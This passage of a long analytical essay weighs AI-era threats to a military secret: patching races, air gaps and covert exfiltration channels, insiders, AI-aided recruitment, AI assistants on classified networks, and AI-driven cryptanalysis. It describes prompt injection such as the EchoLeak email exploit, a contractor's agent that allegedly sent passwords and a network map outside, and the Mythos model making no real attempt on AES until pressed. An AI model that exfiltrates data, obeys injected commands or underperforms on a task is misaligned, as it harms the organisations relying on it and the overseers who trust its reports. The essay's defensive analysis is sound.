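Many of the companies commenting on this race sell something to one side of it. OpenAI, which credits AI with finding the PHP flaws first, sells the models that defenders use to search for flaws. Wiz, which called the flaws some of the worst in the history of software, sells cloud security. GreyNoise sells warnings about attacks, so its count of only two successes is more convincing because a higher count would have been better for its business. Mozilla, which expects defenders to win, doesn't sell a model, but Firefox updates itself on most users' computers, so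 Mozilla largely avoids the slowest step.

### How long a head start lasts

Defenders can get a head start on weaker attackers if AI companies give them new models first. That head start can last roughly until open-weight models match the new ones at hacking. AISI found that this lag, previously 6 to 10 months, is now shorter.

Six months, or about 182 days, is therefore a generous estimate of the head start. If the defender found a flaw on the first day and the repair took as long as PHP's, 71 days would pass between the report and the release, leaving 111 for installation. That is enough for an organisation that patches within a month, but not for one that has to replace an unsupported system. The PHP leak also shows that the head start can end early, because once details or a patch are public, an attacker no longer needs a model that can discover the flaw.

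The lag gives no protection against a state that builds leading models itself, steals one or gets access through a front company.

### A test that would settle it

A useful measure of whether attackers or defenders are winning is how many of an attacker's exploits still work by the time the attacker can deliver them. Counts of flaws found and patches released don't measure this, because both rise when AI gets better, whichever side is ahead.

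A state could measure this on a copy of one of its own classified networks. One team would search for flaws and repair them with the best model available to it, under the same rules for testing and downtime as the real network. A second team, without seeing the first team's results, would search with a different or newer model and try its exploits every week. The testers would record how many flaws both teams found, how long each repair took to reach the last machine, and whether the second team reached a planted file before the repairs stopped it.

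The state would have to repeat the test with each new generation of models. If the second team's working exploits fell to almost none and stayed there as its model improved, that would be strong evidence for trusting well-built systems. If each new model again gave the team access to the network for long enough to copy the dispersal plan, the army would do better to keep the plan off that network.

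## Whether isolated networks and trusted people keep secrets in

An army that takes the dispersal plan off its ordinary network usually keeps it on a computer with no outside connection, which only people with clearances may use. The army then has to worry about what those people carry to and from the computer, and what they might say.

### What an air gap stops

An air gap stops any attacker who has only an internet connection, because someone has to carry the attacker's program inside. The tools that scanned the internet for the PHP flaws could not have reached an air-gapped computer, and neither could an AI agent running on a rented server.

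People use the term "air-gapped" loosely. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* applies it to SIPRNet and JWICS, the Pentagon's networks for secret and top-secret material, but Shachtman wrote in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (2010) that both had "only the thinnest of connections" to the public internet. Attackers can still use an indirect connection. According to ThaiCERT's *Operation Highland Discovered* (2026), spies got into networks that had no direct internet access by first breaking into connected systems, and stayed for up to ten years.

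Even a fully isolated network regularly takes in data and equipment from outside. Maps, intelligence reports and software updates have to come in, technicians bring laptops and spare parts, and every machine came from a supplier. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024), a survey of attacks on isolated networks, lists the ways in as infected drives and discs, tampered hardware or software from a supplier, configuration mistakes, and employees tricked by an attacker.

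Isolating a classified network therefore conflicts with patching it, because someone has to carry each patch in. Suppose staff make 50 transfers a week into the network that holds the plan, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of bringing in hostile code that the checks miss. The chance of at least one infection in a year would be about 23%. With one transfer a week it would be about 0.5%, but known flaws would stay unpatched for longer.

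The security company ESET (2021) reviewed all 17 toolkits then known to have attacked air-gapped networks and found that every one used USB drives to move data both in and out. Spies have kept using this method. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports a later ESET finding that a group called GoldenJackal stole information from European governments' air-gapped machines on at least three occasions. Aviatrix, a cloud security company, describes a 2026 campaign in which another group, ScarCruft, also crossed air gaps on removable media. An infected drive is easier to find than a chip altered in a factory, so a list of discovered attacks may understate the risk from suppliers.

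### Agent.btz and Stuxnet

In 2008 a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) called Agent.btz spread through American military networks, including classified ones. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, said a foreign intelligence agency had put it on a flash drive, which somebody plugged into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. He called it the most significant breach of US military computers ever, according to the Associated Press (2010). CHDS, an American centre for homeland security studies, quotes him as saying that until then "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated".

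The worm was a variant of one that the security company Symantec had rated a very low risk the year before, but the Pentagon took nearly 14 months to remove it. General Kevin Chilton, who led US Strategic Command, asked how many computers were on the network and still had no answer after more than a month.

Shachtman reports that some of the troops who fought the worm doubted that a government had sent it, and one officer said it was never clear how much information the worm had collected or whether any of it got out. The worm could open a backdoor and contact its controllers, but only with an internet connection. Without one, its controllers might never have learned that it had reached a classified computer.

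Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, attacked industrial control systems, particularly in nuclear facilities. It used zero-days and infected USB drives to reach isolated networks, according to *RAMBO* (Guri, 2024). Its best-known target was the Iranian uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where it made centrifuges run at damaging speeds. Outside experts generally attribute it to the United States and Israel. Stuxnet also collected information about the Siemens software projects it found, as SecurityWeek notes, but it could do its damage without any contact with its makers.

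Sabotaging an isolated network requires getting into it, but stealing a plan from it also requires getting the plan out. If the network has a 23% chance of being infected each year, and an intruder then has a 10% chance of getting the plan out, the yearly chance of the plan being stolen is about 2.3%.

Stuxnet's makers had to learn about the plant in advance, because they could not direct the worm once it was inside. An AI agent might need less preparation, since it could explore an unfamiliar network and decide by itself which files mattered. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes ECHOTRIBBLE, a US Army programme for similar agents. They would work in air-gapped environments with little human oversight, copy themselves to nearby machines and report back as little as possible. Nobody outside the programme knows whether it has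 produced a working tool. The most capable models need far more computing power than an office laptop has. An agent small enough to carry in on a flash drive would therefore be weaker than the models in the AISI tests, unless it could use a larger model already running on the network.

### Signals from an isolated computer

An intruder who has no removable drive to carry files out can try to make the computer send a signal through what researchers call a covert channel. A program on the infected machine varies something a nearby device can detect, such as heat, sound, light or radio noise, in a pattern that encodes the data.

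*SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) describes such a channel, built from the power supply of a USB port, and compares it with earlier ones. The table shows some of the highest rates from that comparison, together with Guri's RAMBO, which uses radio noise from a computer's memory. The last two columns show how long it would take to leak a secret at those rates.

| Channel | Receiver | Highest reported rate | 256-bit key | One-megabyte file |
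|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor heat (BitWhisper) | Heat sensor in a nearby computer | 8 bits per hour | 32 hours | 114 years |
| USB power (SPECTER) | Someone or something watching a USB mouse | 1 bit per second | 4 minutes | 93 days |
| Magnetic field (MAGNETO) | Phone | 5 bits per second | 51 seconds | 19 days |
| Internal speaker (CASPER) | Microphone | 20 bits per second | 13 seconds | 5 days |
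| Radio noise from USB data (USBee) | Radio receiver | 640 bits per second | 0.4 seconds | 3.5 hours |
| Radio noise from memory (RAMBO) | Radio receiver | 1,000 bits per second | 0.3 seconds | 2.2 hours |

At 10 bits per second, in the middle of this range, a 256-bit encryption key takes about 26 seconds to send and a one-megabyte file takes just over nine days.

The radio signals carry only a short distance. RAMBO reached its top speed at up to 3 metres, with 2 to 4% of the bits wrong. At a tenth of that speed, it worked without errors at 7 metres. For SPECTER's radio version, the antenna had to touch the USB cable. Light can carry signals much further. Guri reports that cameras with a line of sight can read signals from a computer's indicator lights at tens or even hundreds of metres.

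All of these experiments began with the attacker's program already running on the computer. SPECTER also requires administrator rights, and its signals can interrupt the attached device or set off notifications that a user might notice. None of the 17 sets of tools in ESET's review relied on such a channel, probably because a flash drive can carry more data in one trip than RAMBO could send in years.

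Slow channels are more worrying when an intruder can condense the secret. Suppose the brigade's hiding places lie somewhere in a square 400 kilometres on each side, and the enemy needs each position to within 10 metres. There are 1.6 billion possible positions, so 31 bits are enough to specify one, and 620 bits give the positions of all 20 trucks. A channel carrying 10 bits per second could send them in about a minute. The file that contains them may be thousands of times larger because it also holds maps and fuel tables. Older spying tools mostly collected whole files by type or keyword. An AI agent that could read the plan could pick out the positions and send just those 620 bits.

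### One-way links and shielded rooms

A one-way link, or data diode, lets information travel in only one direction. A common design has a light source at one end of a glass fibre and a light sensor at the other. If the sensor is on the secret side, updates and reports can come in, but the secret side has no light source to send anything back. A more capable adversary can't change that by finding a flaw in the software.

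The sender never receives confirmation that a file has arrived, so it has to add extra data that lets the receiver correct errors. Hostile code can still come in with an update, but it then needs another way out. There usually is one, because headquarters has to send orders to its battalions. A gateway could limit outgoing traffic to short messages in a fixed format, say 1,000 bits a day. That would stop an intruder from stealing an archive, but the 620 bits that reveal the trucks would fit within one day's limit. To protect such a small secret, a person has to compare each message with the order it is supposed to contain, and even then an intruder might hide bits in details that look harmless, such as spacing or timing.

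The usual defence against radio leaks is a shielded room, or Faraday cage, whose metal walls weaken the radio waves that pass through them. In the RAMBO tests, the signal was about a thousand times weaker at 7 metres than at half a metre, and a receiver at 7 metres could only just use it. If a room weakened the signal by a factor of a million, a similar receiver half a metre away on the other side of the wall would be unable to distinguish it from background noise.

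Low-frequency magnetic fields pass through an ordinary Faraday cage, and the MAGNETO experiment used them to send data from a computer to a nearby phone. The PowerHammer experiment sent data along the mains wiring. Guards therefore have to keep phones outside, and engineers have to filter the power supply and cover the windows. Guri also recommends keeping equipment for secret material apart from other equipment, a practice called red-black separation. He is less hopeful about detectors for covert signals, because ordinary electronic noise causes many false alarms, and about monitoring software, because an intruder with high privileges can bypass it.

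These measures cost little compared with a weapons programme, and most of them work even against signals nobody has thought of yet. Keeping every phone and radio out of the building removes the receiver for most channels, including any that a superhuman system might invent, but it is much harder to keep out the people who work there.

### One insider

John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s. He supplied the key lists for American cipher machines, so the Soviets could read naval messages without breaking the ciphers. A month's keys fit on a few sheets of paper. After leaving the Navy, he kept supplying secrets through a friend, his brother and his son until the FBI arrested him in 1985, about 17 years after he began.

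Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables in 2010. The Pentagon had banned flash drives after Agent.btz, but Manning used CDs. The Washington Post, quoted by the blog emptywheel, noted that the new defences had not prevented the transfer.

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had wide access because he maintained computers, and Guri notes that he reportedly took documents out on portable storage. Jack Teixeira, who was behind the 2023 Discord leak, was also a computer technician, in the Massachusetts Air National Guard. His job was to keep the systems working, and he did not need to read assessments of the war in Ukraine to do it. Colleagues noticed him looking at intelligence but did not report every instance.

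None of the four needed an exploit. Digital storage also let Manning and Snowden copy more than was possible in Walker's day, when someone would have noticed a spy photographing hundreds of thousands of reports.

### Two hundred people

If each of the 200 people who know the dispersal plan independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking it each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Over five years, it rises to about 63%. If only 20 people knew the whole plan, the yearly risk would be about 2%.

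The 0.1% figure is made up and may be too high. Roughly four million Americans hold clearances, so at that rate about 4,000 of them would leak something every year. Prosecutors charge only a handful a year, although they would miss careless leaks and spies who are never caught.

The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate the real leak rate in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), to find out whether large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could stay hidden. In his model, if each of N people has a chance p of exposing the secret in a year, the chance that it is out after t years is 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N. He worked out p from three secrets that had come out: the NSA surveillance that Snowden revealed, the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which American doctors left black patients untreated, and flawed forensic work at the FBI. His lowest estimate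 was about four leaks per million people per year. At that rate, the chance of the brigade's plan leaking would be 0.08% a year and about 2% over 25 years.

Critics objected that Grimes used only secrets that had come out. Secrets that are still safe can't appear in such a sample, so it makes people look more likely to leak than they are. In the surveillance case, however, Grimes underestimated the leak rate per informed person, because he counted the NSA's whole workforce of around 30,000 when far fewer people knew enough to expose the surveillance. His formula also gives odd results for a group that shrinks over time, because the calculated chance that the secret has already come out can fall.

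For a war plan, the larger problem is that Grimes measured public exposure. Walker's spying would not have counted as a leak for 17 years, although the Soviet Union had the keys the whole time. In the model, people also leak independently of one another, but Walker recruited three accomplices from his family and friends. The 18% is best read as a reason to count how many people know the plan and to ask which of them need all of it. If each battalion commander knew only that battalion's hiding places, one commander's leak might expose five trucks instead of 20.

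### Whether AI could recruit an insider

A foreign intelligence service that recruits an insider usually has to find someone with access, make contact, win trust, learn what the person wants and then arrange to receive the secrets. AI could help most with the early steps. A model can search thousands of public profiles for people who mention both a clearance and money trouble, and write to each of them in fluent, personal language. Some recruitment already starts online. In 2017 a Chinese intelligence contact posing as a headhunter used LinkedIn to approach Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer who was in debt, and Mallory went on to sell secrets.

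Experiments on AI persuasion test something much easier than getting a trusted person to reveal a secret. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online against either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political views, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the cases where the two weren't equally persuasive. GPT-4 is now old, so current models would probably do better.

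Someone who changes their mind about a policy after a ten-minute debate risks nothing, while a cleared official who passes on a war plan risks decades in prison. The official is also trained to recognise and report recruitment attempts. No university could ethically run an experiment on recruitment, because it would have to follow cleared people for months and see whether they did something they believed to be a crime. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that AI can win arguments with strangers, and doesn't show how often AI could turn an official into a spy.

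An attacker also can't retry recruitment as freely as a software attack. It can test a thousand exploits in private, but every official it approaches has something to report. Suppose a state uses AI to contact all 200 people who know the plan. If each has a 0.1% chance of agreeing, the state has an 18% chance of finding a traitor. If each also has a 5% chance of reporting the contact, the chance that nobody reports it is about 1 in 28,000. The brigade would almost certainly learn that someone was after the plan and could draw up a new one.

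An AI system is more likely to succeed when the insider doesn't know there is anything to report. It could pose as a colleague and ask for a password, or persuade a technician to install a program that looks useful. The technician would then bring the attacker's code onto the isolated network without doing anything that feels like treason.

### AI assistants behind the gap

Armed forces are now putting AI on their isolated networks themselves. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, that will deploy their systems on the Pentagon's Impact Level 6 and 7 networks. Level 6 holds information up to Secret and Level 7 holds highly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). The department was already using commercial models for work on classified systems.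 In September 2026 a senior Pentagon official told reporters that it had moved about 90% of that work from Anthropic's models to other companies' models, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

An assistant is most useful when it can search everything, and compartments exist to prevent exactly that. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, told German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, that if every analyst's assistant knew all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window". An analyst who works on Iraq could ask for the real names of agents in Asia. (Raymond runs a company that sells a remedy.)

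Suppose an agency has ten compartments of 200 people each, nobody belongs to more than one, and each person has a 0.1% yearly chance of leaking. Each compartment's secrets then have an 18% yearly risk of leaking. If a shared assistant answers anyone's questions about all ten compartments, 2,000 people can reach every secret, and the yearly risk to each secret rises to about 86%.

The main protection is to keep the secrets out of the model. In retrieval-augmented generation, the documents stay in a library separate from the model. When an analyst asks a question, the system searches only the documents that the analyst may see, passes the relevant passages to the model and, in many secure versions, erases the exchange afterwards. An Iraq analyst who asks about China gets no secret answer because the library open to that analyst contains no secret documents about China. The search system enforces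 this limit, so the protection doesn't depend on the model refusing to answer.

That protection weakens if the model trains on the secrets. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon planned to let companies train models on classified data in accredited data centres, which would embed surveillance reports and battlefield assessments in the models. Nobody can then delete one report from the model as they would from a library, or reliably stop the model from repeating it to someone not authorised to see it. Training a separate model for each compartment, with the same access rules as the compartment's documents, would be safer, but it would be expensive and lose much of the benefit of searching across compartments.

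Pentagon leaders also have reasons to merge data. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* quotes the deputy secretary's complaint in October 2026 that outdated classification procedures were "trapping vital data in stovepipes". Some of those barriers are accidents of bureaucracy and others are compartments that work as intended, and an AI tool that assigns classification labels would have to distinguish between them. Documents that a user is authorized to read can also reveal something more sensitive when combined. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom gave the example of an assistant that combines maintenance, supply and deployment records into a forecast of which units will be unready for action. No single document contains that forecast, so none carries the right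 label for it.

An attacker can also give an assistant commands by hiding them in a document it will open. This attack, called prompt injection, can work because language models read instructions and data as the same kind of text. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites the 2025 EchoLeak exploit, in which a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out sensitive data without the user clicking anything. An assistant on an isolated network couldn't send data outside, but if it had access to several compartments, it could copy a secret from one into a report for another, where an insider could read it.

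Forough and colleagues survey a hardware defence called confidential computing. The processor runs the assistant in a protected area that even the computer's administrator can't read, and it gives other machines cryptographic evidence of which program is running there. That would have limited what a technician like Teixeira could see. But confidential computing doesn't stop a command hidden in a document the assistant is allowed to open, and Forough and colleagues find that no established system yet protects an agent end to end, including its memory, tools and messages to other agents.

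Staff may also use AI assistants that nobody approved. One official told Vincent that a task that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid AI subscription. IBTimes UK, citing a WIRED investigation, reported that an Accenture contractor connected a personal Claude agent to a Pentagon system for about two months, and that the agent appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture said an independent investigation found the allegations without merit. The system was on the Pentagon's unclassified, internet-connected network, and there is no evidence that anything classified leaked. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, said isolated networks could also be at risk, because malicious code could behave normally on an unclassified system and then act differently after someone moved it to a classified one without adequate review.

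## Whether encryption holds

The missile brigade's orders have to leave the isolated network, and an enemy can record them on the way. Encryption should still keep them secret. A one-time pad does this no matter how intelligent the enemy is or how many computers it has, but it needs so much key material that armies seldom rely on it. Nearly all other encryption depends on mathematical problems for which nobody has published a fast solution.

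### What no intelligence can break

In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon published a definition of perfect secrecy. A cipher has it if seeing the encrypted text C doesn't change the odds of any message M:

P(M = m | C = c) = P(M = m), for every message m and every encrypted text c that can occur.

Suppose headquarters can send the brigade one of four two-bit orders: 00 for "stay", 01 for "scatter north", 10 for "scatter south" and 11 for "come home". Headquarters and the brigade share a two-bit key drawn at random, so each of the four possible keys has a probability of 1/4. To encrypt an order, headquarters compares it with the key bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. For example, the order 01 with the key 11 becomes 10. The brigade recovers the order by comparing the encrypted text with the key in the same way.

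An enemy who intercepts 10 can work out which key each order would have needed, but that doesn't help:

| Order | Enemy's estimate before | Key that would produce 10 | Enemy's estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 (stay) | 50% | 10 | 50% |
| 01 (scatter north) | 25% | 11 | 25% |
| 10 (scatter south) | 12.5% | 00 | 12.5% |
| 11 (come home) | 12.5% | 01 | 12.5% |

The proof is short. Exactly one key turns a given order m into a given text c, and that key has a chance of 1/4, so P(C = c | M = m) = 1/4 for every order. Since this is the same for all four orders, P(C = c) is also 1/4. Bayes' rule then gives

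P(M = m | C = c) = P(C = c | M = m) × P(M = m) / P(C = c) = (1/4) × P(M = m) / (1/4) = P(M = m).

The argument works for a message of any length n, with 1/2ⁿ in place of 1/4. A superhuman system could try every key, but it would get every possible message of that length and have no way to tell which one headquarters sent.

The pad hides only a message's content. If headquarters transmits only in a crisis, the enemy learns something from the transmission itself, so headquarters should send a message of fixed length every hour, whether or not it has anything to say. An enemy who can alter the signal can flip its first bit, which turns "stay" into "scatter south", without being able to read either version. The army therefore needs a separate check that each message is genuine. Some checks withstand unlimited computing power, as the pad does, and use only a little more key.

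### The price of the pad

Shannon measured uncertainty in bits. A message whose possible values have probabilities p has uncertainty H(M) = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 1.75 bits for the four orders in the table. Perfect secrecy requires the key to have at least as much uncertainty as the message (H(K) ≥ H(M)).

With perfect secrecy, an enemy who has the encrypted text still has H(M) bits of uncertainty about the message. Learning the key would remove all of that uncertainty, because the text and key together give the message. But learning the key can't remove more uncertainty than the key itself contained, H(K), so H(K) must be at least H(M). In practice, an army needs about one fresh random bit of key for every bit it sends, and someone has to deliver the key in advance.

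Providing enough pad is easy for short orders. If the brigade sends 1,000 bits a day, a ten-year pad takes up less than half a megabyte. But a drone that sends video at ten million bits a second would use 108 gigabytes of pad a day. The number of pads also grows quickly with the size of the army. If each of 1,000 units needed to talk privately with every other unit, the army would need 499,500 pads.

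The army also can't safely use a pad twice. If two messages are encrypted with the same pad, a patient analyst can compare the encrypted texts to cancel out the key, and can often recover both messages from the difference that remains. In the 1940s a Soviet office printed some pad pages in duplicate, which helped American code-breakers in the Venona project read at least parts of about 3,000 messages. Sending a new pad over an ordinary encrypted link would make it no safer than that link. And a spy like John Walker, who sold the US Navy's key lists, could copy a pad just as easily.

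### Security that depends on effort

Armies mostly use ciphers with computational security, which means that an enemy could break them in principle, but every known method would take an infeasible amount of computation. The most common is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the United States adopted in 2001. Its smallest version, AES-128, can protect gigabytes of messages with a single 128-bit key.

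An enemy who can guess part of a message could try every key until one gave the expected text. With 128-bit encryption there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At 10¹⁸ keys a second, trying them all would take about 10¹³ years, roughly 800 times the age of the universe. A million times as many computers would still need about ten million years, so an AI adversary can't break the encryption just by guessing faster.

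However, no proof rules out a shortcut for breaking ciphers of this kind. A general proof that no shortcut exists would also settle the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. That question has been open for over fifty years. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, adds that even if the answer were yes, the effect on encryption would depend on how fast the solving method was.

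Trust in a cipher therefore comes from experts having tried and failed to break it. This is much weaker evidence than the proof for seL4, and it depends on how good the experts were. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a cipher that had reached the fourth round of a competition run by NIST. According to Communications of the ACM, the attack took about 62 minutes on one core of an ordinary processor. It relied on a theorem published in 1997. An AI system that has read most of the mathematical literature might be very good at noticing when an old theorem can be used to attack a newer cipher.

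### What quantum computers would change

AES works only if both sides already have the same key, which public-key cryptography lets strangers agree on in public. In the elliptic-curve version, everyone knows a starting point G on a curve and a rule for adding points. Headquarters picks a secret number a and publishes aG, which means G added to itself a times. The brigade picks a secret number b and publishes bG. Each side can then compute abG and turn it into an AES key. An eavesdropper sees aG and bG but has to recover a or b to compute abG. On ordinary computers, the best established method for doing so takes about 2¹²⁸ steps for P-256, a common curve. RSA, an older system, similarly depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors.

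A large quantum computer would solve both problems quickly, using an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. Today's machines are far too small. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reports that the largest number a quantum computer has factored "without cheating" is 15. But it warns against waiting until quantum computers beat ordinary ones at factoring, because even conservative estimates suggest that they would break real keys less than three years later.

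A quantum computer would weaken AES much less. Grover's algorithm, the best general quantum method for searching, would find a 128-bit key in about 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸. At a billion steps a second that would take nearly 600 years, and the steps have to follow one another, so a hundred machines would be only ten times as fast as one. A 256-bit key brings the number of steps back up to about 2¹²⁸.

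Public-key encryption matters for recorded traffic because the recording contains the exchange that set up the AES key. Suppose headquarters sends a cable in 2026 naming an informant, and the name must stay secret for 20 years. If the enemy records the cable and gets a large quantum computer in 2040, it can read the name six years too early. Replacing all the army's encryption in 2030 would not prevent this, because the enemy already has the old message. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the NSA as saying that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information" to decrypt later.

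Digital signatures are less urgent to replace. A signature proves that an order or a software update came from the holder of a secret key, and a forgery made in 2040 can't change what a commander did in 2026. American deadlines reflect this difference. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA*, the most important federal systems must use post-quantum methods to agree on keys by the end of 2030 and to sign messages and software by the end of 2031. NIST will disallow RSA and elliptic curves altogether after 2035. Past cryptographic transitions took 10 to 20 years.

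### HAWK and seven-round AES

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that its Mythos model developed. Mythos had already found mistakes in encryption software, but these attacks target the underlying mathematics.

One attack was on HAWK, a candidate for a new post-quantum signature standard. HAWK publishes a disguised version of a simple grid of points, and its secret key undoes the disguise. Mythos found a hidden symmetry, a way to move the grid so that it lands exactly on itself. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would help an attacker, but had not shown whether anyone could find one efficiently in HAWK. The attack took Mythos about 60 hours, after HAWK had survived two years of expert review.

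For HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge for researchers, the work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the attack took three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The larger versions remain out of reach. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reports Anthropic's estimates that the work fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ basic operations for HAWK-512 and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for HAWK-1024. At 10¹⁸ operations a second, 2¹⁰⁸ would still take ten million years. But restoring HAWK's strength would have meant doubling the size of its keys, which would have removed much of its appeal, and the designers withdrew it.

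The attack on AES-128 was far less damaging. AES scrambles each block of data in ten rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much margin the full cipher has. Mythos improved an existing attack on seven rounds. That attack looks up values in a huge table of intermediate results, and one stage had to try 256 possible values for each lookup. Mythos invented a kind of fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to guess. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but the attack still improved overall by a factor of 200 to 800.

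To use the attack, an enemy would have to persuade the defender to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ blocks of the enemy's choosing, or about 6 × 10³² bytes. That is billions of times more than all the world's computers store. The attack also works on only seven of the cipher's ten rounds. The best published attack on all ten is only about four times faster than trying every key.

The cost may matter more to a state than either attack. Anthropic estimates that each result cost about $100,000 in computing at its public prices, a tenth of what Generous and colleagues assume a human team would spend to produce one promising idea. The researcher who guided the HAWK work was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. Mythos later developed an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The attack runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, while the best earlier one needed about 2⁸⁶ steps.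 Many ciphers in use have been studied much less than AES, and a cipher that a military designed in secret may be one of them.

Mythos at first made no serious attempt at the AES problem, reporting that there was nothing to find in the most-studied block cipher in existence. It made progress only after a researcher repeatedly told it to look for something worth publishing. A model's failure to break a cipher is therefore weak evidence that the cipher is strong, unless the people running the model can show how thoroughly it searched for an attack.

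The HAWK-256 attack is much easier to check than the AES attack, because anyone can run its code and see whether it recovers a key. The AES attack is impossible to run, so two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers, spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was right. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) warns that models are better at producing results that look real than results that are real. This is a smaller obstacle to AI code-breaking than it may seem, because a state that wants to read messages can test whether the attack decrypts them.

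### The lattice papers

The main replacements for RSA and elliptic curves are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST has standardised ML-KEM, which two computers use to agree on a key, and ML-DSA, which creates digital signatures.

Both use something like school equations with errors added on purpose. Someone multiplies a large public table of numbers, A, by a secret list, s, adds a list of small random errors, e, and publishes the result, b = As + e. (All the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, like hours on a clock.) Anyone could solve the equations for s if there were no errors, but each step of the usual method magnifies the errors until they obscure the answer.

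In an unstructured lattice, every number in A is random. ML-KEM uses a structured lattice, in which A is made of blocks of 256 rows and each row is the one before it, shifted by one place with a change of sign. A block of 65,536 numbers then depends on only 256, which makes the calculations fast and the keys small. FrodoKEM, an unstructured alternative, has public keys about 13 times as large. Even so, *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) puts an ML-KEM key exchange at 2,272 bytes, compared with 64 for an elliptic-curve one. An attacker may also be able to exploit ML-KEM's structure.

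On 30 November 2026, after two weeks of rumours that AI had broken the internet's encryption, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results found by an unreleased Claude model. One paper gives a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA faster than earlier methods, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses.

A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose the old method takes 2ⁿ steps for a key of size n and the new one takes 2^(1000 + n/2). For n = 200, the old method takes 2²⁰⁰ steps and the new one takes 2¹¹⁰⁰, which is far slower. The new method is faster only when n is above 2,000.

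Outside cryptographers called the real algorithm "galactic", meaning that it is better in theory but needs far too much computation to use. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports their estimate that it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the weakest versions of the standards. Bringing that down to 2¹²⁸ would require a reduction by a factor of at least 2⁸⁷². Mythos reduced the computation needed to attack HAWK-1024 by a factor of 2¹⁰⁶, its largest gain on any version of HAWK. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) adds that the attack needs a quantum computer with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

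### Why Anthropic changed its mind about lattices

Anthropic still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key algorithms available. But in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), it says that the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices and are "a limited signal" that someone may find weaknesses in them.

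When an attack improves, engineers usually respond with a larger key. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* explains that if engineers scaled up the standards in a certain way, the standards' resistance to quantum computers would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. Larger keys might therefore add less security than planned. The algorithm also shows that quantum computers can do something with these lattices that experts hadn't expected, and an improved version might do more.

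The company's confidence in unstructured lattices rose because the other three papers support the security of these lattices, and the quantum algorithm gives no advantage against them. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* says the papers relate lattice problems to one another and refine estimates of how well existing techniques work. Such links can raise confidence because if a solution to problem B would also solve problem A, and experts have long failed to solve A, then B is probably hard too.

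People had checked only part of this work when the papers came out. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 independent cryptographers, saw the results in advance and gave what it called an initial assessment of what they would mean for encryption in use. Martin reports that no human mathematicians had independently checked the proofs. Anthropic had written them in Lean, which confirms that each proof establishes a formal statement of the result, but only AI models had compared those statements with the papers' claims. If a statement didn't match the claim, Lean could accept a proof of the wrong result, just as a program can be verified against a bad specification.

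These checks matter less for the practical conclusion than for the theoretical one. If the proof of the quantum algorithm is wrong, ML-KEM is as safe as previously thought, and if it is right, the attack still requires too many resources to be practical. A mistake in the other three papers would matter more to anyone who used them as a reason to move to unstructured lattices.

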